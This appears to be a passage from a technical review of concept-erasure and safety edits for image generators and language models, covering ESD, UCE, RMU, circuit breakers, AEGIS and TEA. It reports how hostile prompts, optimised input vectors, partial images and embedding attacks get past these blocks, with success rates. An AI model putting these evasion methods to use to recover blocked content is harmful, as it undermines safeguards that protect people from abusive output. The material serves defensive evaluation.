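$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad s = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

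For the input $h = (1, 3)$, the original matrix gives $(2, 4)$, and the runtime edit changes this to $(0, 4)$. The folded matrix gives $(0, 4)$ directly, without extra code or time.

The change to the weights is

$$W' - W = -s\,(W^{T}s)^{T} = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has rank one, so every column is a multiple of the same vector, $s$. The smallest possible LoRA has the same form. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the matrix has a million entries, but 2,000 numbers can describe it. The fold therefore leaves most of what the layer does intact.

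If the layer adds a constant vector $b$ after the multiplication, the developer multiplies $b$ by $I - ss^{T}$ as well. To subtract a fixed amount of the steering vector instead, the developer only needs to replace $b$ with $b - \alpha s$, although that edit performed badly in CASteer's tests. The LEACE edit is a matrix multiplication plus a constant, so the developer can fold it into the weights too.

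#### Projection and reflection

The published formula for folding uses a projection, but CASteer's main experiments used a reflection. A reflection can be folded in the same way, and in the example it gives

$$(I - 2ss^{T})\,W = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The projection sets the first row of $W$ to zero. Any matrix with $(1, 1)$ as its second row would have given the same result, so $W'$ alone isn't enough to recover the original first row. The reflection only reverses that row's sign. In general, a projection discards information at the layer where it acts, while a reflection keeps all of it in another form.

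That is a reason to use projection when other people will hold the weights, but reflection suppressed far more nudity in SDXL. Even projection discards information only at the layer it edits. The text encoder still represents the word "nude", and the other layers of the image network still contain whatever they learned about bodies.

#### Edits that cannot be folded

A clipped edit cannot be folded into the weights because it is not linear. A matrix that sends $c$ to $c'$ must also send $-c$ to $-c'$. The clipped reflection sends $(3, 4)$ to $(-3, 4)$, so a matrix that did the same would send $(-3, -4)$ to $(3, -4)$. But the clipped edit leaves $(-3, -4)$ unchanged, because that activation points away from the concept.

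Conditional edits have the same problem. DSAS and SHIFT multiply the edit by a score that depends on the activation, and CAT passes the activation through a small network. A developer could ship these parts as extra layers in the model file, but the model would need special code to run them. A user who skipped those layers would get the original model back, so this is still a runtime edit in practice.

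Folding also requires one vector per layer for the whole generation, because the weights are the same at every denoising step. CASteer uses one vector per layer on SDXL and SANA, but on Stable Diffusion 1.4 it uses a separate vector for each step. Its nudity results on that model (7 detections with clipping and 12 without) therefore come from edits that a developer can't fold. A developer could instead average the vectors across steps or project out all of them. Averaging might weaken the block, and projecting out many directions would remove more harmless content, so each version needs its own tests.

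The unclipped edit on SANA is a fairer guide to how CASteer would perform once folded into the weights. It left 9 detections, compared with 2 for the clipped edit, which is a modest loss for an edit that stays in the weights file.

### ESD and UCE, two early edits to image models

Training avoids the restriction to matrix multiplication. Because a network is nonlinear, training can change its response to one kind of input while leaving its response to another nearly the same, without adding a separate condition that a user could delete.

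#### ESD

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* introduced ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which turns a standard generation technique against the unwanted concept. At each step, an image generator usually predicts the noise twice, with the prompt and without it, and exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. ESD trains the model to go the other way. A frozen copy of the original predicts the noise in a partly denoised image twice, once without a prompt ($n_0$) and once with the concept as the prompt ($n_c$). These two predictions give the training target:

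$$n_{\text{target}} = n_0 - \eta\,(n_c - n_0)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the strength. Training shrinks the squared distance between this target and the edited model's prediction for the concept. Suppose one entry of the predicted noise is 2 without a prompt and 5 with the prompt "nudity". At $\eta = 1$, the target is $2 - 3 = -1$, which is as far below the value without a prompt as the original prediction was above it.

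The method needs only the concept's name, because the model generates its own training images. Training took 1,000 updates with one image each. The developer can choose which weights to change:

- ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, so it acts mainly when the prompt names the concept. This suits an artist's style.
- ESD-u changes the other layers, so it can suppress nudity that the prompt never mentions. Used on Van Gogh's style, it also removed parts of that style from pictures in the manner of other artists.

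On the I2P prompts, ESD-u reduced detections of exposed body parts from 796 to 134. Raising the edit's strength $\eta$ from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity removed from 83% to 92%, but it also increased the drop in recognition of ordinary objects from 7% to 34%.

ESD-x did well at removing artists' styles in a small study. Thirteen people saw five real works by an artist and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely another picture was to be by the same artist. Pictures from the unedited model averaged 3.21 and those from ESD-x averaged 1.12. The artists' own works averaged only 3.85, so people found the task hard.

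Putting the edit into the weights leaves the user no filter to switch off, but later researchers recovered erased concepts by fine-tuning. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* is therefore wrong to state that the edit "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights".

#### UCE

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced the training with a formula. Their method, UCE, changes the matrices that turn the encoded prompt into the keys and values for cross-attention. The developer lists phrases to edit and phrases to preserve. For each edited phrase, with encoding $e_i$, the developer also chooses a new output $o_i$, which might be the original output for "art" in place of an artist's name, or the output for an empty prompt in place of "nudity". Each preserved phrase, with encoding $p_j$, should keep its original output.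 The new matrix $W$ is the one that minimizes

$$\sum_i \|W e_i - o_i\|^{2} + \sum_j \|(W - W_0)\,p_j\|^{2}$$

where $W_0$ is the original matrix. If $S$ stands for the sum $\sum_j p_j p_j^{T}$, setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in one step:

$$W = \Big(W_0 S + \sum_i o_i e_i^{T}\Big)\Big(S + \sum_i e_i e_i^{T}\Big)^{-1}$$

As a small example, let the unwanted phrase have the encoding $(1, 0)$ and a harmless phrase $(0, 1)$, and let the original matrix send them to $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$. If the developer wants the unwanted phrase to act like the harmless one, the formula gives

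$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

which sends both phrases to $(0, 3)$. With fewer phrases than dimensions, the matrix in the second bracket has no inverse, so a developer has to add a stabilizing term. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) lists a regularization setting of 0.5 for this method.

The whole edit takes less than a minute. The table compares it with ESD-u on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The object results come from Gandikota and colleagues and are averages over ten classes, each erased separately. The nudity counts come from Gaintseva and colleagues.

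| | Unedited | ESD-u | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures in which a classifier recognized the erased object | 78.2% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| Pictures in which it recognized the other objects | 78.2% | 63.2% | 79.8% |
| Exposed body parts on I2P prompts | 646 | 121 | 182 |

UCE is clearly better on objects, where it removed more and damaged less. ESD-u is better on nudity, probably because UCE changes only how the model processes the prompt, and the I2P prompts seldom mention nudity explicitly. In one of CASteer's tests, GPT-4o recognized Van Gogh's style in 95% of pictures both before and after the UCE edit.

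The formula can handle many concepts at once, but output quality drops when there are too many. With 100 artists erased, the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell only from 31.32 to 30.08. With 500 erased, it fell to 21.06, and FID rose from 14.5 to 72.4. In this test, one small matrix per layer had to satisfy constraints for 1,000 artists. The model's encodings have only 768 dimensions, so the matrix could not satisfy all the constraints exactly, which probably explains part of the decline.

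#### Their later standing

ESD and UCE now serve mainly as baselines. Several newer methods left fewer than 25 detections on the nudity test in the table, but researchers still run ESD and UCE in 2026 because they are simple and well known. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* uses both, and *FlowErase-RL* (2026) uses ESD in its work on flow-matching models.

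Newer architectures limit both methods. Kumar and colleagues found that the original ESD is incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 because ESD relies on a fixed noise schedule. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), UCE applies to any model with linear cross-attention projections, including some generators that don't use diffusion. A successor called MACE trains a separate LoRA for each concept and then merges them with a formula. This lets it erase up to 100 concepts, but the separate training takes much more compute.

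### Offensive words inside pictures

An edit that blocks nudity won't block a picture of a panda holding a sign with a slur on it. Kumar and colleagues built a test set for this problem, ToxicBench, and trained an edit to address it. They used 437 offensive words and 218 prompt templates for images containing writing. GPT-4 suggested a harmless substitute close in meaning for each word, and they kept 100 of the word pairs for testing.

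They generated a matched pair of pictures for each training prompt, and the model learned to produce the harmless one from the offensive prompt:

$$L = \left\| w(t)\,\big(f_\theta(I_{\text{off}}(t),\, t,\, \phi(y_{\text{off}})) - I_{\text{ok}}\big) \right\|^{2}$$

In this formula, $I_{\text{off}}(t)$ is the offensive image with noise added, $\phi(y_{\text{off}})$ is the encoded offensive prompt, and $f_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the clean image. $I_{\text{ok}}$ is the harmless version, and $w(t)$ gives more weight to the steps where the writing forms.

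They trained LoRA matrices only in the few attention layers that earlier work had found responsible for drawing text. When they instead trained all the attention layers of that type in Stable Diffusion 3, the edit garbled offensive words far less.

Software measured the effect by reading the writing in each picture and counting the fewest single-character changes needed to turn the closest match into the intended word. A high count means the writing is far from the intended word, which is desirable for offensive words but not for harmless ones.

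| Model | Offensive words, before | After | Harmless words, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1.84 | 5.47 | 2.27 | 4.34 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 1.85 | 6.57 | 1.67 | 5.45 |
| SDXL | 2.11 | 7.80 | 2.35 | 7.10 |

The edit garbles offensive words more than harmless ones, but not by much, especially on SDXL. Kumar and colleagues criticize an earlier method, AURA, for this kind of general damage. In their own user study, recognition of offensive words fell from 79% to 27%, and of misspelled offensive words from 76% to 11%. Recognition of harmless words also fell, from 83% to 55%. That loss would be hard to accept in a product that generates posters or shop signs. The result for misspelled words is the most encouraging, because the training data did not include them.

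The edit is a set of LoRA matrices, which the developer has to add to the main weights before release because a LoRA in a separate file is as easy to leave out as a runtime edit.

### Training language models away from a topic

Language models have no picture to replace, so researchers have trained the activations directly. The two best-known methods, RMU and circuit breakers, push the activations on unwanted text away from their usual values and try to keep the activations on other text unchanged.

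#### RMU

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted to remove dangerous knowledge about biology and computer security from models. They wrote a large set of multiple-choice questions, WMDP, on topics close to the dangerous material, and developed a training method to lower a model's score on these questions. The method was called CUT in an early version of the paper but is now better known as RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning).

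The training compares the activations $M(x)$ of the edited model with those of a frozen copy, $M_0(x)$, at a single layer. On dangerous text $x_f$ it moves them by a chosen vector $u$, and on ordinary text $x_r$ it keeps them where they were:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|M(x_f) - (M_0(x_f) + k u)\|^{2} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\|M(x_r) - M_0(x_r)\|^{2}$$

The number $k$ sets how far the activations move, and $\alpha$ sets how much the second term counts. In the early version, $u$ is a steering vector, computed by taking the model's activations when told that it is a novice at a subject and subtracting its activations when told that it is an expert. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes RMU as sending the activations towards a large random vector instead. The training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it, which saves memory.

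The table gives the early version's results. Guessing at random would score 25% on WMDP. MMLU is a general exam.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, edited | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B, edited | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

The overall MMLU score dropped only slightly, but scores for virology and computer security, the harmless subjects closest to the blocked topics, fell sharply. Scores for college biology and college computer science held up. Li and colleagues had used general Wikipedia text as the ordinary text because the method worked less well when that text resembled the dangerous material. The training therefore had little information about how harmless virology differs from bioweapons.

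A runtime edit can do about as well on these questions. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that Zephyr-7B's computer security score fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, while its MMLU score fell from 58.9% to 58.1%. A developer hosting the model could choose whichever form is more convenient. In an open release, however, a runtime edit leaves users with the original, unedited model, a difference the exam scores don't measure.

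Li and colleagues proposed their method mainly for hosted models, whose providers could remove dangerous knowledge before serving them. They trained a simple linear classifier to find the right answers in the edited model's activations, and it did only slightly better than chance. This is good evidence that the edit does more than superficially hide the knowledge, but it does not rule out that the knowledge remains in a less accessible form. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) tests that possibility with several techniques that leave the weights unchanged, so any knowledge they recover must have survived the edit.

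*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes RMU as efficient but criticizes it for disturbing activations regardless of which features carry the dangerous knowledge.

#### Circuit breakers

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but the model can still produce the activations that lead to a harmful answer if an attack gets past the refusal. Zou and colleagues' method trains the model so that those activations no longer lead to a usable answer.

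They considered RMU's random target and found that its strength needed a lot of tuning. Their preferred loss makes the new activation on harmful text perpendicular to the old one:

$$L_{\text{harm}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(M_0(x_f),\, M(x_f))\big)$$

The loss is zero once the two activations are at right angles, so training does not push them further apart. For example, if the original activation is $(3, 4)$, a new activation of $(4, -3)$ gives zero loss. A second loss, as in RMU, penalizes any change on ordinary text. The first loss has nearly all the weight early in training, but the two are weighted equally by the end.

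A model that already refuses harmful requests rarely produces the activations the method needs, so Zou and colleagues removed the requests from the training text and trained on the harmful answers alone. They also included examples of proper refusals in the text to preserve, so that the edit would not damage the model's existing behaviour.

The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests. The average covers plain requests and nine kinds of attack. MT-Bench measures conversational ability on a scale of 1 to 10.

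| Model | Plain requests | Attack on activations | Average | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 57.8% | 73.7% | 76.7% | 7.60 |
| Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | 4.9% | 6.2% | 9.8% | 7.53 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.4% | 91.2% | 38.1% | 8.05 |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 1.2% | 8.7% | 3.8% | 8.00 |

The attack on activations matters most for open weights, since a user who can change the code could carry it out. The results look strong, but they apply only to the attacks tested. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) later reported a 100% success rate with a modified attack on the model's input vectors. Circuit breakers are therefore better evidence that activation training can stop ordinary misuse than that it can stop someone with full access to the model.

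### What developers say they release

Some makers of open image models say they change the weights for safety before release but say little about how. Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, reports using fine-tuning and "safety LoRAs" at the model level, guided by attempts to provoke harmful output. This is the clearest public statement that a major developer uses trained edits of the kind described here.

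Black Forest Labs (2026) says that targeted work after the main training of its FLUX.2 models reduced vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% before release. It also says that outside evaluations found more than ten times fewer vulnerabilities for serious risks than in other leading open image models. These figures are relative, so how much vulnerability remains depends on the starting rate. If half of the test attempts had originally succeeded, a 77% reduction would leave a success rate of 11.5% and a 98% reduction would leave 1%.

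Neither company says it used activation editing. "Post-training mitigations" could mean fine-tuning on safe images, a method like ESD, or something else. Outside researchers cannot repeat the work from such a description or tell whether the developer measured damage to harmless images.

The developers present these edits as one layer among several. The model card for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 dev* starts with filtering the training data, and the company says standard moderation during deployment can handle most or all of the remaining vulnerabilities to CSAM and nonconsensual intimate images. The safety text on Replicate's *stable diffusion 3.5 large* page also mentions filtered data, notes that testing was mainly in English, and recommends that other developers run their own tests and add safeguards. NVIDIA's *flux.2-klein-4b* card, for a smaller FLUX.2 model, tells users to add content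 filters, abuse monitoring and access controls.

A hostile user with a private copy can ignore that advice, which leaves only the safeguards the developer put in the weights. Even less public information is available about video models, since Casper and colleagues found only data curation in Alibaba's report on Wan2.x.

### What edited weights reveal

In October 2026, Deng, Li and colleagues showed in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* that someone with both the original and the edited weights can often identify which concepts the developer erased, and how many. Their method, TRACER, searches a large vocabulary for the words that best account for the differences between the two sets of weights. It takes seconds and generates no images.

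They tested it on models from which they had erased everyday objects, and counted a result as correct only if it listed every erased object and no others. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, they tried twelve erasure methods, including ESD and UCE, and identified the full set in 94% to 100% of the models in each test. Some of these sets contained 20 objects. The method worked about as well on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. On two video models, it was correct in every test but one, where it identified sets of three objects 90% of the time.

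Comparing the pictures the two models produce is slower and less reliable. When Deng and colleagues used ESD to erase one object, the comparison found it in 82% of cases, but it found only 16% of the erased objects when they erased five. TRACER found all of them in both tests.

Discovering that a model blocks nudity hardly matters, because most developers would announce the block anyway. Discovery matters more if a developer has erased particular people at their request. An attacker could then recover a list of names that those people wanted to keep private, and would know which ones to try to restore. The search covers only words in the attacker's vocabulary, so it might miss an obscure name, but anyone with a particular person in mind can add that person's name to the vocabulary.

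TRACER also needs the original weights for comparison, so it cannot be used if the developer makes the edit before the first release and never publishes the unedited version.

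## Testing the block against hostile prompts and partial images

Most of the results so far come from tests with ordinary prompts. A hostile user can search for inputs that the edit fails to block without changing any weights. Resistance to that search matters wherever the user cannot simply delete the edit.

### Kinds of hostile input

The simplest test uses prompts that never name the blocked content but still lead to pictures of it. Many I2P prompts happen to fit this description, and newer test sets were written to include them.

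A stronger test uses a program to search for the input, changing the prompt a little at a time and keeping the changes that bring the output closer to the blocked content. The result may be a string of words, which anyone can type into a hosted service. It may also be a vector that matches no word, which only someone who controls the code can feed to the model. The search needs a copy of the model, which anyone can download when the weights are open. Researchers often skip the search and reuse published sets of optimised prompts, such as Ring-A-Bell and P4D. This is a weaker test because those prompts were not optimised against the edit being tested.

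Testers can also give the edited model part of a picture, either by masking an area for it to fill in or by having the unedited model start a picture for it to finish. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) runs the generation process backwards from a reference picture to produce a noisy latent that still carries traces of the picture. The edited model then generates from that latent. Image-editing software often works this way, so the test is close to ordinary use.

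### Seven erasure methods

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, applied tests of several kinds to the same edited models. They erased ten kinds of object, such as churches and golf balls, and three artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using seven methods. All seven change the weights, so none is a runtime edit. Three of them are UCE and the two versions of ESD. The others are:

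- RECE, which repeats a formula-based edit like UCE's for text encodings that still bring the concept back.
- Gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training so that the model gets worse at the concept.
- Task Vector, which trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often and then changes the original weights in the opposite direction.
- STEREO, which searches for hostile prompts and then trains the model against them.

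The table shows how often a classifier recognized the erased concept. The last column shows how often it recognized other concepts, where higher is better.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Optimised vector | Optimised words | Picture one-tenth done | Picture one-fifth done | Added noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
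| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |

Every method looks successful with ordinary prompts, but an optimised vector raises UCE's rate from 4.4% to 71.2%, not far below the 78.0% that the unedited model reached in the partly finished picture test. STEREO's rate rises only from 0.0% to 6.3%, but STEREO does more damage to other concepts, which the classifier recognized in 52.8% of its pictures, compared with 75.0% of UCE's.

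The noise test adds extra randomness while the picture forms, to check whether the edit has only steered the model away from a region it can still reach. It makes 24 attempts for each prompt and keeps the picture that best matches the erased concept. A rate of 21.9% means that the best of the 24 pictures showed the concept for about a fifth of the prompts. This is much less recovery of the concept than if 21.9% of single attempts had shown it.

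Recognition rates are nearly useless for the masked pictures because the classifier saw the whole picture, while the model had drawn only the masked area, about a fifth of it. The rates were 61.7% to 69.1% for the edited models and 77.7% for the unedited one. The CLIP score inside the mask is more informative. It was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for Task Vector, 24.8 for gradient ascent, 23.9 for ESD-u and 22.7 for STEREO.

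### Avoiding a concept and removing it

Lu and colleagues explain these differences by distinguishing two possible effects of an edit. In *guidance-based avoidance*, the model can still draw a church, but the edit interferes with how the prompt guides it there, so other inputs may still produce one. In *destruction-based removal*, the edit makes pictures of churches unlikely under any input, so the model draws the nearest thing it still can. They place UCE and both versions of ESD on the avoidance side and gradient ascent on the removal side. Task Vector and STEREO fit neither description neatly.

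Most of the evidence for distinguishing removal from avoidance is in the table. UCE and ESD fail when the tester optimises the input, supplies an unfinished picture or adds noise, while gradient ascent resists all three. On its own this is a little circular, since "removal" could just be a name for resisting attacks. In a separate experiment, Lu and colleagues increased the strength of each edit and recorded what the model drew in place of the concept. Gradient ascent and Task Vector settled on a consistent substitute, as one would expect if the prompt still guided the model towards churches but its knowledge of them had been removed, while ESD produced a scattered mixture. This supports the distinction but doesn't prove it, because they acknowledge that avoidance can also lead to a consistent substitute.

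General damage to the model may explain some of the apparent removals, since a model that draws other objects badly will also draw churches badly, whatever the input. But it can't fully explain the result for gradient ascent. With the optimised vector, the model trained by that method drew churches only 0.6% of the time, while it still drew other concepts recognizably about half the time.

The optimised vector may also overstate how much knowledge remains in the edited models. Textual inversion, which produces the vector, can teach a model a new subject from example pictures, so some of UCE's 71.2% may come from the examples. An unfinished picture may also overstate it, because the picture already contains part of the church. This matters for deciding whether an edit removed knowledge, but much less for a developer who only wants the content not to appear.

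A method can pass one test and fail another because the tests use different kinds of input. STEREO is trained against hostile prompts and resists them well, but it is less resistant when it starts from a picture that the unedited model has partly generated. Its failure rate rises from 3.2% to 21.2% as the starting picture becomes more complete. RECE fails 7.2% of the time against optimised words and 58.2% of the time against an optimised vector, probably because a free vector can take values that no string of words produces. The results on masked pictures contradict the classification, since ESD-u, an avoidance method, scored lower inside the mask than gradient ascent did.

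### Which side activation edits fall on

A runtime edit is avoidance because it leaves all the original weights in place. A folded projection is mostly avoidance too, because it discards information only at the layers it changes. Of the seven methods, UCE is the most similar to a folded edit, since both use a formula to change cross-attention matrices. UCE did worst against the optimised vector.

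That comparison may understate the robustness of activation edits. UCE acts on particular phrases, whereas an edit like CASteer acts on activations, so an optimised input has to produce the blocked content without producing the activations the edit detects. This should be harder than evading UCE, but how much harder has to be tested.

The block will probably work less well on unfinished pictures. SHIFT barely reduced Snoopy's presence when it edited only the last two of four generation steps, and an edit applied to an unfinished picture from an unedited model would similarly miss the early steps.

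### AEGIS and the attacker who knows the defence

*AEGIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a runtime edit against all three ready-made kinds of prompt and against an attacker who knows how the edit works. The method edits attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. The developer writes a plain description of the blocked content, called the anchor, and measures how closely each head's output on other prompts resembles its output on the anchor. A regression that favours small sets of heads then picks those that best separate unsafe prompts from harmless ones. About a tenth of the heads accounted for nearly 70% of the total importance.

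During generation, the program changes each chosen head's output $v$ to

$$v' = v - \alpha\,\omega\,\|v\|\,\hat{a}, \qquad \omega = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\cos(v, a)}{\beta}\right)\right)$$

where $a$ is the head's output on the anchor and $\hat{a}$ is the same vector scaled to length one. The gate $\omega$ is zero when the two outputs do not resemble each other and reaches one when their similarity is $\beta$. If $v = (3,4)$ and $\hat{a} = (1,0)$, the similarity is 0.6. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gate is fully open and the result is $(-2, 4)$, whereas a projection would stop at $(0, 4)$.

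The table gives the share of pictures with detected nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. MMA, like Ring-A-Bell, consists of optimised prompts.

| Method | I2P | MMA | Ring-A-Bell | Indirect wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 73% | 94% | 98% |
| AEGIS | 2% | 1% | 9% | 3% |
| SAeUron | 11% | 58% | 64% | 70% |
| AdvUnlearn | 3% | 8% | 1% | 17% |
| UCE | 18% | 28% | 68% | 30% |
| ESD-u | 39% | 58% | 96% | 80% |

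For violence, AEGIS reduced the rate from 49% to 3% on Ring-A-Bell and from 65% to 0% on indirectly worded prompts. The nudity detector counted feet, armpits and bellies, so it was more likely to raise false alarms than to miss real cases, which makes the low nudity rates more convincing.

The result for indirect wording overstates AEGIS's advantage, however, because Huang and colleagues chose its heads using prompts of that kind, though not the same ones. When they trained the other methods with such prompts too, ESD's rate fell from 80% to 0% and AdvUnlearn's from 17% to 0%. Image quality fell for ESD but improved for AdvUnlearn on both FID and CLIP score, although they say that the gains reduced quality for the other methods. Much of AEGIS's lead on this test therefore seems to come from the choice of training prompts.

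To simulate an attacker who knows the defence, the researchers had a program adjust a few tokens of each prompt. The program tried to make the chosen heads' outputs less like the anchor, so that the edit would not act, while keeping the prompt close to the original. It learned to avoid the edit, but the share of unsafe pictures stayed near zero regardless of how the two aims were balanced.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds because neither of the attack's aims rewards an unsafe picture. If the chosen heads carry the unwanted content, a prompt that reduces their activity is probably a prompt for something else. The prompts moved sharply away from the originals as the evasion improved, so the attack may have failed because they no longer asked for the unwanted content.

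A real attacker would search for anything that makes the edited model produce the content, regardless of which heads responded. The AEGIS team also chose the attack's objective, and the result shows only that an attack with this objective fails. An attack by an outside group that optimised directly for nudity, with the edit running, would be much better evidence.

AEGIS did less well on FLUX.1. Detected nudity fell from 39.0% to 7.5% on MMA, but only from 86.3% to 47.8% on Ring-A-Bell and from 85.4% to 39.7% on indirect wording. Nearly all the nudity percentages for edited versions of FLUX.1 match whole numbers of images out of 67, which suggests that each was measured on 67 images. With a sample that small, the true rate behind the 47.8% could be anywhere from about 36% to 60%.

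### Other steering methods

A method can do well on ordinary prompts and still do badly on hostile ones. SAeUron, which edits sparse autoencoder features, had a rate of 11% on I2P but 58% to 70% on the three hostile sets. A rival team ran this test with the default settings, which may have put SAeUron at a disadvantage. But Wu and colleagues also found it weak against nudity, with 372 of 612 detections left on I2P.

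ActErase has the lowest published attack success rates. Sun and colleagues report an average of 0.6% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 over seven sets of prompts, compared with 69.2% for UCE and 1.3% for STEREO. Most of these sets seem to have had about 100 usable prompts, so ActErase and STEREO differ by less than one picture per set on average. One of ActErase's seven figures, 0.06%, is too small for a set of that size and is probably a misprint. A more serious limitation is that most of the prompts came from ready-made collections.

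Gong and Zhou (2026), in *DSS*, report that their runtime method erased the target in 91.0% of cases on average, across several categories and kinds of hostile prompt. Rates for earlier defences ranged from 18.6% to 85.9%. If the rate is the share of attempts the edit stopped, about one in eleven still succeeded.

The near-zero results all come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1. On the newer FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, Facchiano and colleagues did not get close to zero, even against ready-made prompts. They also report that their method only partly suppresses nudity when a prompt describes intimacy without mentioning nudity. In the same tests, UCE had no visible effect on FLUX.1, with 72.3% on Ring-A-Bell against 70.7% for the unedited model. Some of what remains on these newer models is detector error, but results on a 2022 model are still a poor guide to how an edit will perform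 on a current one.

### TEA, a rival that changes the text encoder

*TEA*, by Farashah, Shi and colleagues, retrains the text encoder and leaves the image network unchanged. It uses 50 prompts that describe nudity, each with five harmless counterparts. A small discriminator network learns to tell the two kinds of prompt apart from the encoder's output, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. A second training term keeps the harmless prompts' encodings close to their original values. Training takes about five seconds, and the finished model runs at its usual speed.

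A short inequality explains why this should work. Let $R_c$ be the chance of nudity on prompts that ask for it, and $R_h$ the chance on harmless prompts. Then

$$R_c \le R_h + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d$$

where $d$ is twice the largest gap that any classifier in a suitable family can find between the two sets of encodings. If harmless prompts lead to nudity 1% of the time and the best classifier flags 53% of one set and 50% of the other, then $d$ is 0.06 and $R_c$ is at most 4%. The bound is only as good as the family of classifiers, and it applies to prompts like those in the two sets. It says nothing about an input that somebody has optimised to lie outside them.

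The block cut the average success rate of three sets of hostile prompts (MMA, Ring-A-Bell and P4D) from 92.6% to 1.1% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and from 42.8% to 7.5% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. When the researchers retrained the encoder only on the words that named the concept, rather than on every token, the rate on MMA was 28.3% instead of 1.2%, because the encoder's attention layers spread the meaning of "nude" to the words around it.

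FLUX.1 uses two encoders of the same design as Stable Diffusion 3.5's, so the researchers reused the retrained encoders in it without further training. How well the block appears to work depends on the detector. NudeNet flagged 48.1% of the pictures on Ring-A-Bell and 13.2% on P4D, while LlavaGuard flagged 16.5% and 0.8%. The paper's examples of attacks that NudeNet counted as successful show clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs.

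*TEA* also shows that conditional edits can fail under attack. One method in its comparison, GLoCE, adds a small module to the image network that acts only when a gate detects the target, much like the conditional activation edits described earlier. After GLoCE was used to erase ten celebrities, a classifier still recognized them in 5.2% of pictures from ordinary prompts and 38% of pictures from inputs optimised against the edited model. TEA's rate under the same attack was 4%. With 50 attack pictures per method, the attack succeeded 19 times against GLoCE and twice against TEA, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

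TEA is pure avoidance by Lu and colleagues' definition, because it removes nothing the image network has learned. Yet it resists optimised prompts better than most methods that retrain the image network, so resistance to prompts is poor evidence of removal. It may only mean that the edit blocks text prompts well. TEA has no obvious defence against an unfinished picture that already shows the blocked content.

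### A minimum set of tests

*No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) combines ready-made prompts, prompts optimised with access to the edited model, and an audit of the latent space. That is a reasonable core, but for its ready-made prompts it generates only one image each, and the same prompt can fail with one random seed and succeed with another. A developer should run at least the following, on the unedited model as well as the edited one:

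1. Ordinary and indirectly worded prompts, with several seeds each.
2. Two or more ready-made sets of hostile prompts.
3. Inputs optimised against this particular edit, with the edit running and with an objective that rewards the blocked content. People who did not design the edit should run this test and report how long they searched.
4. Unfinished and masked pictures, scored only on the part that the edited model drew. For nudity, the starting pictures must show adults.
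5. Harmless neighbours and ordinary captions, to measure the damage.

Two detectors should score the pictures, and people should check a sample of those on which the detectors disagree.

A low attack success rate is weak evidence that a block works unless the developer has also checked that the edit didn't ruin the images. When Huang and colleagues applied their edit to randomly chosen heads, the attack success rate fell to between 0% and 1% on every nudity test, lower than with the carefully chosen heads. But FID, which rises as image quality gets worse, went from 69 to 260.

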